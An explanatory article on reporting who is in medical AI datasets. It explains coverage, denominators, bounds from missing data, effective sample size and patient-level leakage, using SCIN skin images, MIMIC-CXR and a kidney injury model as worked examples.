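# Reporting the composition of medical AI datasets: denominators, datasheets and data cards

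## Records, contributors and attributes

A medical AI dataset is a collection of health data that developers use to build a computer model or measure how well one works. The data may be tables of blood results, chest X-rays, recordings of heart sounds, or a mixture. For example, a dataset might contain skin photographs, each with a diagnosis as its *label*, the answer that the model should learn to give. During training, a program compares the model's prediction for each photograph with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring later predictions closer to the labels. After enough rounds, the model can predict a diagnosis for a photograph that has no label.

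A model can do very well on the data it trained on and badly on new data, so developers set part of the dataset aside. The model learns from the *training data*, and developers then test it on the *test data* by comparing its answers with labels that were not used in training. Many projects also keep a smaller *validation set* for decisions during development, such as when to stop training. In *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models*, a doctoral dissertation on predicting kidney injury in hospital, Cao (2024) randomly divided 278,813 patients: 64% for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing. Cao's model makes a new prediction every six hours, about 15 in an average stay. If the split had put some of a patient's predictions in training and others in testing, the test would partly have measured how well the model fitted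 patients it had trained on.

That example contains two things to count, records and contributors. A *record* is one item in a dataset, such as an image, a hospital visit or a row in a table. A *contributor* is whoever supplied data, usually a patient or volunteer. The two counts are equal only when each contributor supplies exactly one record. *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* (Ward, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a real collection of skin images, for which adults in the United States photographed their own rashes and moles. Each contributor sent one to three pictures, so the collection has more records than contributors. Cao kept only each patient's first hospital stay in the main dataset, but kept every stay in a second dataset from the University of Michigan, which has 165,359 stays from 97,506 patients.

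### How an attribute gets into a dataset

An *attribute* is a recorded characteristic of a contributor, such as age, sex, ethnicity, skin type or length of illness. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024), which sets out the STANDING Together recommendations on documenting health data, uses the term broadly enough to include employment, language and blood test results. Contributors who share one value of an attribute, or a combination of values, form a *subgroup*, such as women or women over 65.

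An attribute can be collected in several ways, and the method affects how far to trust it. The most direct method is self-report. Ward and colleagues gave contributors optional questions on age, sex at birth, and race or ethnicity, and asked them to place themselves on the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin by how readily it burns and tans. Alderman and colleagues prefer self-report, wherever possible, for any attribute that a person has to assign.

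In routine care, staff usually record a patient's ethnicity. Andrews, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency, completeness and external validity of ethnicity recording in NHS primary care*, examined the records of 25.1 million patients registered with general practices in England. In these records, a clinician or administrator enters ethnicity as a dated code, as they would a diagnosis, so a patient can accumulate conflicting codes over the years. Andrews and colleagues used each patient's latest code. Of patients with any ethnicity code, 3.1% had at least one earlier code for a different broad group, as did 32.2% of those whose latest code was Mixed.

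Linking records to another source can fill in missing values. English hospitals record ethnicity separately from general practices, and Andrews and colleagues used the hospital entry when the general practice had none. Where both sources recorded ethnicity, they agreed for 93.5% of patients overall but only 34.8% of those in the Mixed group. The filled-in values are therefore much less certain for some groups than for patients overall.

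Finally, somebody can estimate the attribute from the image. In the skin collection, dermatologists assigned a Fitzpatrick type from the photographs, and for many images it differed from the type the contributor had given. Two trained annotators without clinical backgrounds, one in the United States and one in India, also rated each submission on the Monk scale, which has ten skin tones. Ward and colleagues found that the ratings varied with the annotator's location, so the same pictures have two skin tone distributions. If a paper reports "skin type" without saying how it was obtained, readers can't tell which of these it means.

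A computer can also produce the value. Andrews and colleagues derived each patient's level of deprivation from a postcode, and some curators use *imputation*, a statistical method that fills in missing values. Imputation can make an attribute look complete even though nobody has given any more answers.

*Missing data* are values that nobody asked for, the contributor did not give, somebody lost, or a curator removed to protect privacy. The Michigan hospital data had no central venous pressure readings for anyone. About half of the contributors to the skin dataset left out their age, sex and ethnicity. Where fewer than ten people shared a combination of identifying details, Ward and colleagues changed some values to "unknown" or merged them into a larger group. Missing values are seldom spread evenly across groups of people. In England, patients with dementia, diabetes, high blood pressure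 or learning disabilities were at least four percentage points more likely than average to have an ethnicity code. Staff have more chances to enter a code for people who see doctors more often.

An attribute with no missing values is also worth checking, because exclusions may have made it complete. Andrews and colleagues excluded patients whose sex was unknown or neither male nor female, so their data has no missing values for sex.

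### Three fractions

Suppose a dataset has one photograph from each of 100 patients. A form asked for their ethnicity, and 40 patients answered, 10 of whom said they were Black. A paper could report that 40% of patients gave their ethnicity, that 25% of those who answered were Black, or that 10% of all patients were recorded as Black.

*Coverage* is the share of all contributors for whom the dataset holds a value, here 40%. The *share among known* is a group's share of the contributors with a value: 10 of 40, or 25%. The *share of all* is the group's recorded members as a share of every contributor, including those whose ethnicity is unknown: 10 of 100, or 10%. The number under the line is the *denominator*. It is 40 for the share among known and 100 for the other two. The fractions fit together by multiplication:

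share of all = coverage × share among known

In the example, 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10. Any two of these numbers determine the third, and the last two are equal when coverage is 100%. The same arithmetic works for records instead of contributors, as long as all the counts are of records.

The English figures from Andrews and colleagues follow the same pattern. The last column uses general practice entries only, before linkage to hospital data.

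| Fraction | Calculation | Invented dataset, Black patients | English general practice, Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | contributors with a value ÷ all contributors | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% | 78.2% |
| Share among known | group ÷ contributors with a value | 10 ÷ 40 = 25% | 3.0% |
| Share of all | group ÷ all contributors | 10 ÷ 100 = 10% | 2.3% |

Adding hospital records raised coverage to 92.5% and the Black share of all patients to 2.6%, because fewer patients lacked an ethnicity code. The choice of denominator also affects whether White patients appear under-represented or over-represented. They made up 65.6% of all patients, below their 81.0% share of England's population in the 2021 census, but 84.0% of patients with a code, slightly above it. Andrews and colleagues compared the 84.0% figure with the census.

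### A kidney injury model trained mostly on men

Because a model learns from examples, it may work less well for a group if the training data contain few or unrepresentative examples of that group. Developers can check for this by calculating accuracy separately for each subgroup in the test data, but only if the subgroup of each patient is recorded. In the invented dataset, they can do this for only 40 of the 100 patients.

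Acute kidney injury is a rapid loss of kidney function that affects 10–20% of people admitted to hospital. In 2019 Google's DeepMind and the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) published a model, built from the records of 703,782 veterans, that predicted the condition up to 48 hours ahead. The original paper, quoted in Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women*, reported that women were 6.38% of the patients and that the model did less well for them. According to Cao, the model caught 44.8% of episodes in women and 56.0% in men.

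DeepMind had not released the model, so Cao rebuilt a simpler version that the 2019 paper had also tested, a gradient-boosted decision tree, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Cao's reconstruction had an AUC of 82.0% for predicting any kidney injury, against 88.9% for DeepMind's version. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen case than to a randomly chosen non-case, so 50% is no better than guessing. Fierce Biotech reported the reconstruction's AUCs for women and men as if they were the DeepMind model's.

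For kidney injury of any severity, the reconstruction showed only a small gap between women (79.4%) and men (81.9%) at VA hospitals, and practically none at Michigan, where half the patients were women. The gap was large for severe injury, stage 3 or worse. Only 94 women in the whole VA dataset had reached that stage, compared with 2,150 men, so the obvious explanation was that the model had too few women to learn from. Cao tested this by continuing the training on Michigan data, which added 10 trees to the original 160.

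| AUC for severe kidney injury (stage 3 or worse) | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, VA hospitals | 71.1% | 83.9% |
| Original model, Michigan | 76.3% | 82.7% |
| After extra training, VA hospitals | 69.1% | 82.8% |
| After extra training, Michigan | 85.5% | 88.6% |

The extra training roughly halved the gap at Michigan but did not reduce it at the VA. The VA women were slightly older, less often White and much less likely to have heart failure. To test whether these differences explained the result, Cao resampled the Michigan women to match the VA women on average age, race, kidney disease and heart failure. The model still did about as well on the matched women as on Michigan women in general. Cao concludes that a difference in how VA hospitals care for women is the likelier cause, though the study did not observe care directly. In the University of Michigan's *An AI model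 predicting acute kidney injury works*, a news item about the study, Cao says only that patient characteristics were not the sole reason.

The VA figures for women are also based on very few people. The test set had only 88 six-hour periods in which a woman was about to develop severe injury, and these probably came from about 20 women, since a fifth of 94 is about 19. The 95% confidence interval for the 71.1% runs from 65.2% to 77.0%, but Cao's calculation treats each prediction as independent. Several predictions come from the same woman, so the real uncertainty must be wider. The fall from 71.1% to 69.1% after the extra training is too small to draw conclusions from. The gap between women and men is harder to dismiss, particularly because a smaller gap appeared at Michigan, with far more cases.

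Alderman and colleagues cite a kidney injury algorithm that did worse for women "because of sex imbalance in its training data". Cao's results do not support such a simple explanation, and an imbalanced training set does not always produce a gap. *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction* (2024) trained models on intensive care patients of one sex, applied them to the other, and found no problem with the transfer after correcting for how common the condition was in each group. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* (2026) reported an AUC of about 0.82 to 0.84 for both women and men. The number of women in the training data is therefore a reason to test the model on women, but a poor substitute for doing so.

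Cao could run that test because sex was recorded for all 55,746 patients in the VA test set (3,119 women and 52,627 men). Cao found no differences in performance between racial groups, but race was "unknown" for 2,225 of the test patients (4.0%). The model's AUC for these patients as a group cannot be attributed to any particular race.

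## Why a percentage needs its denominator

The Skin Condition Image Network (SCIN) is Ward and colleagues' collection of contributors' own skin photographs. It contains 10,408 images from 5,033 contributions, and they treat each contribution as one person. They first described it in a preprint. Later that year, *Creating an Empirical Dermatology Dataset Through Crowdsourcing With Web Search Advertisements* (Ward, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported the same findings in a journal. The main difference between the two abstracts is that the journal version includes counts.

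| Finding | Preprint abstract | Journal abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 66.72% | 1,732 of 2,596 (66.7%) |
| Younger than 40 | 52% | 1,329 of 2,556 (52.0%) |
| Race or ethnicity other than White | 32.6% | 852 of 2,614 (32.6%) |
| Condition began less than 7 days earlier | 54% | 2,170 of 4,019 (54.0%) |
| Allergic, infectious or inflammatory condition | 89% | 2,523 of 2,835 (89.0%) |

SCIN recorded 852 non-White contributors, but a reader with only the preprint's abstract would probably multiply 32.6% by 5,033 and get about 1,640. The preprint's statement that 32.6% of contributors "reported a non-White racial or ethnic identity" is wrong, because only 16.9% of all contributors reported one. The journal abstract correctly applies the 32.6% to the 2,614 people who answered.

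Readers can also use counts to find mistakes. The body of the preprint gives the fraction behind the 66.72% as 1724/25844, which would be under 7%. The denominator evidently has an extra digit, since 1,724 of 2,584 is 66.72%. The journal version reports 1,732 of 2,596, which is the same percentage to two decimal places, so without the fractions nobody could see that the counts had changed between versions.

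Even the journal abstract, which reports 5,749 submissions and 5,631 genuine images of skin conditions, omits the size of the released dataset. In the preprint, Ward and colleagues started from the same 5,631, then removed 267 duplicates and another 331 submissions for image safety, which left 5,033. The numbers of people who gave their age, sex and length of illness are identical in the journal abstract and the preprint's supplement. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026), which cites the journal article, also lists 5,033 cases for SCIN. So 5,033 is the right total for the journal's figures.

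With the total, a reader can calculate what share of contributors answered each question. Contributors answered questions about their skin problem much more often than questions about themselves. According to the preprint's supplement, 81.2% named the affected body part and 79.9% said how long they had had the problem, but only 52.6% answered the question on race or ethnicity, 51.6% gave their sex, 50.8% their age and 49.7% their skin type. (The supplement's own percentages imply a slightly different total, 5,035.) The supplement counts 2,648 answers on race or ethnicity, 34 more than the 2,614 used to calculate the 32.6%. Those 34 people probably chose "prefer not to answer", since Ward and colleagues left such replies out of their comparisons with the US population.

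### How far the missing answers could move a share

Ethnicity is unknown for 2,419 of the 5,033 contributors. If all of them are White, the dataset has 852 non-White contributors, or 16.9%. If none of them is White, it has 852 + 2,419 = 3,271, or 65.0%. The true share is between these figures, assuming that the people who answered did so accurately.

The same reasoning works for any attribute. Write *c* for coverage, *s* for the group's share among known, and *u* for its share among the contributors whose value is missing. Then:

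true share = *c* × *s* + (1 − *c*) × *u*

The dataset gives *c* and *s* but not *u*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Setting *u* to 0 gives the lowest possible share, *c* × *s*, which is the share of all. Setting it to 1 gives the highest, *c* × *s* + (1 − *c*). They differ by 1 − *c*, the proportion of contributors with no value. Manski and Molinari (2008), in *Skip sequencing*, derived this result for unanswered survey questions, and it needs no assumption about why people did not answer.

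| Finding in SCIN | Coverage | Share among known | Lowest possible (share of all) | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 51.6% | 66.7% | 34.4% | 82.8% |
| Younger than 40 | 50.8% | 52.0% | 26.4% | 75.6% |
| Non-White | 51.9% | 32.6% | 16.9% | 65.0% |
| Began less than 7 days earlier | 79.9% | 54.0% | 43.1% | 63.3% |
| Allergic, infectious or inflammatory | 56.3% | 89.0% | 50.1% | 93.8% |

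A bigger dataset would not narrow these ranges unless a larger proportion of people answered. Dominitz and Manski (2024) make this point about election polls in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*. A 2024 *New York Times* poll of 1,532 voters had a published margin of error of plus or minus 2.8 percentage points, but the pollsters had called more than 113,000 voters, so only about 1.4% responded. If the pollsters know nothing about the preferences of the rest, Dominitz and Manski's formula gives a margin of about plus or minus 49 points. SCIN has a much better response rate, but its missing answers still leave a range 48 points wide, while the usual margin of sampling error for 66.7% of 2,596 people gives a range only about 3.6 points wide.

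A reader can use the range to test a claim by asking how unusual the people who did not answer would have to be for the claim to fail. According to the preprint's abstract, most contributions were of short duration. Only 2,170 of the 5,033 contributors, less than half, reported a condition that began within the past week. For the claim to hold, at least 347 of the 1,014 people who did not answer (34%) must also have had a recent condition. Among those who answered, the figure was 54%, so the claim is probably right, but it depends on an assumption about those who did not.

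Even if every undiagnosed case was something else, 2,523 of the 5,033 contributions, just over half, were allergic, infectious or inflammatory. The data therefore support the claim that most contributions fell into these categories, but not the claim that 89% of the whole dataset did.

Women are 50.4% of the US population. SCIN would have the same proportion if women were only 33% of the contributors who did not give their sex, which is half their share among those who did. The advertising data makes so low a share look unlikely, because 20.1% of women who saw an advertisement clicked on it, compared with 13.8% of men, and both groups were about equally likely to contribute after clicking. However, Google had no gender on record for 74% of the views, so the advertising data is incomplete too.

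The preprint's supplement lists every age band, which makes another flaw in the comparison with the census easy to find. SCIN's shares add up to 100%, but the census shares add up to 78.6%, presumably because they are shares of the whole US population, including children, whom SCIN excluded. People in their fifties are 15.0% of SCIN contributors of known age and 12.7% in the census column, so they appear over-represented. As a share of adults, the census figure is 16.2%, so they are slightly under-represented. People under 40 are still over-represented, at 52.0% of contributors of known age against 38.4% of adults, but using adults as the denominator shrinks the gap from about 22 points to 14.

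### Three kinds of missing data

The share among known is often a reasonable guess for the whole dataset, but only under a particular assumption about why values are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases. Data are *missing completely at random* if the gaps are unrelated to people's characteristics, as when a server loses every tenth form. The confusingly named *missing at random* means that the gaps depend only on recorded facts. For example, older people might skip the ethnicity question more often, but within each age group, people of every ethnicity are equally likely to skip it. Data are *missing not at random* if the gaps depend on the missing value itself, as when people of one ethnicity are more reluctant to state it than others of the same age.

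Suppose a dataset has 100 contributors, 50 under 40 and 50 aged 40 or over. Twenty of the younger group and ten of the older group are non-White, so the true non-White share is 30%. Half of the contributors answer the ethnicity question.

| Who answers | Non-White among the 50 answers | Share among known |
|---|---|---|
| Half of every group (missing completely at random) | 15 | 30% |
| 40 younger and 10 older people, whatever their ethnicity (missing at random) | 16 + 2 = 18 | 36% |
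| 10 of the 30 non-White people and 40 of the 70 White people (missing not at random) | 10 | 20% |

When the gaps in ethnicity data depend on age, the curator can correct the figure by weighting each age group by its share of the dataset. The younger answers are 40% non-White and the older ones 20%. Each age group is half of the dataset, so the weighted estimate is the correct 30%. This only works if the dataset records everyone's age. SCIN lacks age for about half of its contributors, so its curators could not weight by age without first guessing many of the ages. When the gaps depend on ethnicity itself, weighting by age does not help, and the curator cannot tell from the 50 answers that 20% is wrong. Errors can cancel out by chance, but only data missing completely at random give a reason to expect the share among people of known ethnicity to match the share in the whole dataset.

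People who volunteer information are unlikely to be a random selection. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024), a paper on measuring poverty from survey data, calls it implausible that people decline voluntary surveys completely at random, although survey designers routinely rely on a version of that assumption when they weight their results. In SCIN, 21.3% of people aged 18 to 24 who clicked on an advertisement contributed, compared with 9.4% of those aged 65 or over. Taking part therefore depended on age, although these figures are for sending photographs, and willingness to answer questions afterwards may follow a different pattern.

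The missing diagnoses are clearly not random. Dermatologists could suggest a diagnosis in 93% of cases (614 of 658) where the contributor had answered ten questions and three dermatologists looked at the images, but in 59% (452 of 767) where the contributor had answered none and one dermatologist looked. Because the number of dermatologists also differed, the gap can't be attributed to the answers alone. Unusual conditions are also presumably harder to recognise from a photograph than common rashes. If so, the undiagnosed cases would include a smaller share of common rashes than the diagnosed ones, and the 89% would be too high for the dataset as a whole. Ward and colleagues also masked rare combinations of personal details, which creates more gaps that depend on the values themselves.

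The SCIN paper openly assumes in one place that skin type labels are missing completely at random. To compare SCIN's skin types with those in other public datasets, it uses whatever labels the other datasets had. Where only a fraction of a dataset was labelled, it takes that fraction "as representative of the entire dataset". This may have been the only way to make the comparison, but a reader of the resulting chart can't tell how large the fraction was, and so can't judge whether a difference between two datasets is real.

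### The argument for printing the counts

The argument has three premises:

1. A share among known and a share of all can differ greatly, and a bare percentage could be either.
2. When values are missing, the data place the true share only within a range, and a reader needs the coverage to work out that range.
3. Anyone who picks a single figure within the range is making an assumption about the people with no value, and readers can't weigh that assumption without knowing how many such people there are.

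If these premises are right, a paper should report three numbers for each attribute: the group's count, the number of contributors who supplied the attribute, and the total. The general rule is old. Lang and Altman (2013), in *Basic Statistical Reporting for Articles Published in Biomedical Journals*, ask authors to report "numerators and denominators for all percentages" and the total sample size for each analysis. There is a serious objection to each premise.

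Most people who reuse a percentage seem not to look up the counts behind it, even when, as with SCIN, they can be found in the supplement with some effort. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, a review, repeats SCIN's breakdown of conditions without mentioning that it covers only the 2,835 cases with a diagnosis. It also gives eruptions as 5.15%, where the SCIN preprint's figures add up to 55.15%, and one skin type as 30.76% instead of 32.76%. Printing the counts would not have prevented these errors, but it would have made them easier to catch.

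*Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases* (Nijjer, Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes a dermatology chatbot trained on SCIN. The shares it lists for the six skin types add up to 86.9%, while those in the preprint add up to 100%. Each share is about 0.87 times the corresponding one in the preprint, so the denominator seems to have been about 2,900 people, rather than the 2,500 who gave a skin type or the total of 5,033. The two darkest types make up 14.2% of the dataset with a denominator of 2,900, 16.4% with 2,500 and 8.2% with 5,033.

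Google's own announcement has a similar problem. Rao (2024) wrote in *SCIN* that 30% of the conditions had begun less than a day before the photograph, but gave no count. The preprint gives the figure as "nearly 2%" in the text, probably a misprint for 20%, and as 19.4% in the supplement, where the number of people reporting a duration is 4,031 in one place and 4,019 in another. Without a count for the 30%, readers cannot determine where it came from.

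Stating the denominator takes only a few words. Dolphin and Knowles tested their models on 78 SCIN cases, and their caption specifies that women contributed 51% of *cases* and that 41% of *known-age* contributors were 18 to 29. It also reports that sex was unspecified for about 18% of cases and age unknown for 31%. Without those labels, a reader might compare the 51% with SCIN's 66.7% and conclude that the 78 cases included far fewer women. Among cases of known sex, the share is about 62% (51/82), which is much closer.

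The range from 16.9% to 65.0% is too wide to describe how diverse SCIN is, but it is wide because answers are missing, and reporting 32.6% alone does not supply them. A wide range can still answer some questions, such as whether allergic, infectious or inflammatory conditions are the majority. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* likewise notes that bounds of this kind may be wide and still allow comparisons between distributions.

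When skin type is recorded for nearly all images, the missing values have little effect on the percentages. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026), a study of how AI models learn to describe skin disease, uses 3,230 labelled images: 1,524 of light skin, 1,198 of medium, 424 of dark, and 84 with no skin type. The share of dark skin is between 13.1%, if none of the 84 show dark skin, and 15.7%, if all of them do. That range is narrow enough for most purposes, and readers can check it because the four counts add up to the total.

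Recording why a value is missing can also narrow the range. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) deals with a survey of HIV in Malawi, in which some people's status was missing because they had moved away. If moving has nothing to do with HIV status, those people can be left out of the calculation, and only the other missing values widen the range. Suppose SCIN's curators knew that a fault in the web form caused 1,200 of the 2,419 missing ethnicities. Removing those people leaves 3,833 and shrinks the range from 16.9–65.0% to 22.2–54.0%. SCIN's form let people choose "prefer not to answer" or skip the question, so the curators could have reported how many did each.

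Readers can also add their own assumptions. Dominitz and Manski show how to narrow the range when there is reason to believe that the share in the unknown group falls within certain limits. If between 20% and 50% of the people who did not answer are non-White, the non-White share for the whole of SCIN is between 26.5% and 41.0%. Readers who prefer different limits can repeat the calculation from the counts.

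The objection to the third premise is that imputing missing values leaves no range to report. The best evidence for this comes from *FairLLaVA* (2026), a paper on reducing performance gaps between groups in AI models that interpret medical images. *FairLLaVA* reports tests of programs that predict a patient's sex, age and race from a chest X-ray. The programs were trained on two collections of X-rays and tested on two others. The AUC for sex was 95.5% on one test collection and 98.4% on the other. The AUC for race was 89.0% on the only collection with a race result. Age predictions were off by six to seven years on average.

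*FairLLaVA* uses these predictions to train a model, and they may be accurate enough for that. They are less suitable for reporting who is in a dataset, partly because errors do not cancel out when a group is small. Suppose 100 of 1,000 contributors belong to a group, and a program classifies 90% of members and 90% of non-members correctly. It finds 90 of the 100 members and wrongly adds 90 of the other 900, so the group appears to be 18% of the dataset instead of 10%. A curator can correct for this if the error rates are known, but those rates come from people whose answers are on record and may not hold for people who did not answer.

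Manski and Molinari make the same criticism of imputation in surveys. Standard methods assume that values are missing at random given the recorded facts, and researchers then treat the filled-in values as real answers. Imputing ethnicity also raises an ethical problem, because some people have deliberately chosen not to state theirs, and using a program to guess it from a photograph overrides that choice.

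Lang and Altman ask authors to describe any imputation they use. For a dataset like SCIN, the description would have to include the number of ethnicities a program filled in (2,419 of 5,033), which is the same information as in a statement of coverage.

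## Counting patients, images, hospitals and labellers

SCIN's figures are counts of people, but most medical datasets have several possible totals, and a percentage can change with the total. MIMIC-CXR, a widely used collection of chest X-rays, has 377,110 images from 227,835 *studies* of 65,379 patients. A study is one examination with one written report, and it usually has a front and a side view. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) describe the collection process in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*. They listed everyone who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016, then collected all of those people's chest X-rays from the same years.

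A hospital needs the number of patients to know whether people like its own patients are in the dataset, while a developer needs the number of images to know how much training material there is. A group's share of the patients can differ from its share of the images. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, counted both in test data from five chest X-ray collections. Women were 48.3% of the patients (18,289 of 37,841) but 43.9% of the images (52,703 of 120,053), because men had more X-rays each on average.

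Patients are harder to count by age because their age changes between records. Someone with one X-ray at 59 and another at 61 belongs to two age bands, and Lotfinia and colleagues counted such patients in both. Their four bands add up to 40,767 patients, although the test data from the five collections include at most 40,224. Using each patient's age at the first visit would avoid this double counting.

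Skin datasets often include counts of lesions as well as patients and images. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *MSKCC Skin Tone Labeling Dataset* has 4,879 images of 1,257 lesions from only 64 patients. The hospital recruited the patients evenly across the six Fitzpatrick skin types, so each type has roughly 800 images from about 11 people.

### How much a repeated image adds

Ten X-rays of one patient say less about patients in general than one X-ray from each of ten patients. The *effective sample size* is the number of unrelated records that would give the same precision as the records in the dataset:

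effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of records and *m* is the average number of records per patient. ρ (rho) is the *intraclass correlation*, the proportion of the variance that comes from differences between patients. It is 0 when two records from one patient are no more alike than records from two different patients, and 1 when all of a patient's records have the same value.

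The bottom of the fraction, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, is called the *design effect*, which Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, traces to Kish's work on surveys in the 1960s. If each record has variance σ², the sum of *m* unrelated records has variance *m*σ². When the records come from one patient, each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs adds ρσ², so the total is *m*σ²(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). The correlation therefore multiplies the variance by the design effect. For the variance of the mean, this is equivalent to dividing the number of records by the design effect.

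MIMIC-CXR has 377,110 images from 65,379 patients, or 5.77 images per patient. Assuming a within-patient correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4.77 × 0.5 = 3.38, and the effective sample size is about 111,000 images.

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size of MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 377,110 |
| 0.1 | 1.48 | about 255,000 |
| 0.5 | 3.38 | about 111,000 |
| 1 | 5.77 | 65,379 |

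The value of ρ depends on what the researcher is measuring. A patient's recorded sex is normally the same on every X-ray, so ρ is 1 and the extra images add nothing to an estimate of the proportion of women. For questions about who is in a dataset, the denominator should therefore be patients. A model may read one X-ray of a person correctly and another incorrectly, so for accuracy ρ is lower and the extra images help somewhat. Even a small ρ matters when each person supplies many records. In one of Anglin's simulations, each person wrote about 30 texts and ρ was about 0.1. With 20 people, the formula gives 600 texts the same weight as about 154 independent ones.

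The formula also assumes everyone supplies the same number of records. Anglin reports that using the average is a reasonable approximation, but it can overstate the effective sample size. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, for a stroke study, includes a correction by Kerry and Bland that replaces *m* with *m*(1 + *cv*²), where *cv* is the standard deviation of the number of records per patient divided by its mean. If *cv* were 1 in MIMIC-CXR and ρ were 0.5, the effective sample size would be about 60,000, which is fewer than the number of patients, because the people with the most X-rays would dominate the average. Curators can help by publishing how many patients have one image, how many have two, and so on.

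Lotfinia and colleagues tested what happens when researchers ignore the correlation. They shuffled the race labels among patients, so that any difference between the groups was due to chance. They then compared false positive rates, the share of images without a disease that a model labels as having it. A test at the usual 5% threshold should give a significant difference about 5% of the time. This happened 5.2% of the time when they resampled whole patients, and 52% when they treated each image as independent.

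Chance differences in the false positive rate were typically 2.1 times as large as the image counts implied, which gives a design effect of about 4.4 (2.1 squared). The simple formula cannot give a value that high, even with a ρ of 1, because the patients averaged fewer than four images each. The design effect probably exceeded that limit because some patients had many more images than others.

### Patients in both training and test data

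Images of one patient also cause problems when they appear in both the training and test data. Cao avoided this by splitting the kidney injury data by patient. A model trained on scans can learn the shape of a patient's tumour or the settings of the scanner, and its score is too high when these recur in the test data.

Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, measured the size of the effect using 3,064 brain scan slices from 233 recorded patients, each with one of three types of tumour. They trained four neural networks on data divided in two ways. The first method kept all of a patient's slices together. The second ignored which patient each slice came from, which scattered 224 of the 233 patients across more than one part of the data. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the three tumour types, was 3.2 to 4.6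 percentage points higher with the second method. For one network it was 98.2% instead of 93.9%, which implies an error rate of 1.8% when the better estimate for new patients is 6.1%.

Li and Oluwadare found no identical images, so the slices were not copies. They could not establish exactly what the networks had recognised. When they kept the test images fixed and changed only whose slices were in the training data, the effect was significant in one of five planned tests.

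In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) examined a popular copy of the same scans on the data-sharing site Kaggle. The copy mixes the scans with others and omits the patient identifiers. They matched its images to the original release and found that 95.5% of the test images they could trace came from a patient who was also in the training data. Removing 460 near-duplicate test images changed balanced accuracy by less than one point on average. This small change seems to conflict with the previous finding, but the comparison does not measure the effect of patient overlap, because most of the remaining traceable images probably still shared a patient with the training data.

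Splitting by patient has exceptions. Anglin points out that learning people's habits is useful if a model will only ever process texts from people already in the data. This does not apply to a model meant to diagnose new patients.

Developers can only keep patients separate if they know which records belong to the same person. Johnson and colleagues gave each patient a random number and published a file that links every image to its study and patient. The chest X-ray collection VinDr-CXR and the skin image collection Fitzpatrick17k have no patient identifiers, so Lotfinia and colleagues had to treat each image as a separate patient. Identifiers can also be ambiguous, as in the brain scan data, where some differ only by a letter at the end. If those belong to the same people, the dataset has 209 patients instead of 233. The dataset's author advised treating them as 233 individuals, but Li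 and Oluwadare could not check this without the original hospital files.

### Attributes linked from another database

Researchers usually take the age, sex and race of MIMIC-CXR patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of clinical records from the same hospital. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*, for a model that writes X-ray reports. Of the 60,547 patients in their version of the data, they found a recorded age and sex for 57,270 (94.6%) and a recorded race or ethnicity for 47,855 (79.0%). They warn that the others "may differ systematically from the analyzed subset". One reason to expect this is that race came from admission records, which 12,692 patients did not have. Many of those patients had probably gone home from the emergency department and were presumably less ill.

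This is good practice, and the counts let readers see what remains uncertain. Black patients are 17.1% of the 47,855 with a recorded race, or about 13.5% of all 60,547. However, 9.6% of the 47,855 are recorded as "other or unknown". If race is unknown for everyone in that category, it is known for only 71.5% of all patients.

The overall figures also hide a difference between the training and test data. Patients in the training data had an average age of 56.8 and 63.3% were White, compared with 67.7 and 74.5% in the test data. A paper therefore needs separate counts for the two sets.

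When a patient's records conflict, researchers can choose different values. For race, Fan and colleagues used the value recorded at the earliest admission, while Lotfinia and colleagues used the one recorded most often. Patient counts also vary. *RTEX*, a paper on generating captions for X-rays, gives 64,588 patients for version 2.0.0 of MIMIC-CXR, while Johnson and colleagues reported 65,379 patients with the same number of images and studies. Each count should come with the dataset version and the rule for choosing among conflicting values.

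### Hospitals

Suppose five hospitals each contribute 200 patients with a disease, and only Hospital A records ethnicity. Hospital A contributes 100 Black and 100 White patients. A model detects the disease in 70 of each group, and in 720 of the 800 patients at the other four hospitals. It finds 70% of cases in patients recorded as Black and 86% of cases overall (860 of 1,000). The model did equally badly for both groups at Hospital A, perhaps because the hospital has older scanners or sicker patients, but a paper that compared the 70% with the 86% would suggest that the model works less well for Black patients.

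The equal result at Hospital A also does not show that the model is fair elsewhere. The 720 cases detected at the other hospitals could include 90% of every ethnic group, or 112 of 160 Black patients (70%) and 608 of 640 others (95%). Nobody can tell which, because those hospitals did not record ethnicity. Ethnicity is recorded for 20% of patients, but they all come from one of the five hospitals, so adding more patients from Hospital A would not show whether the model is fair at the other four.

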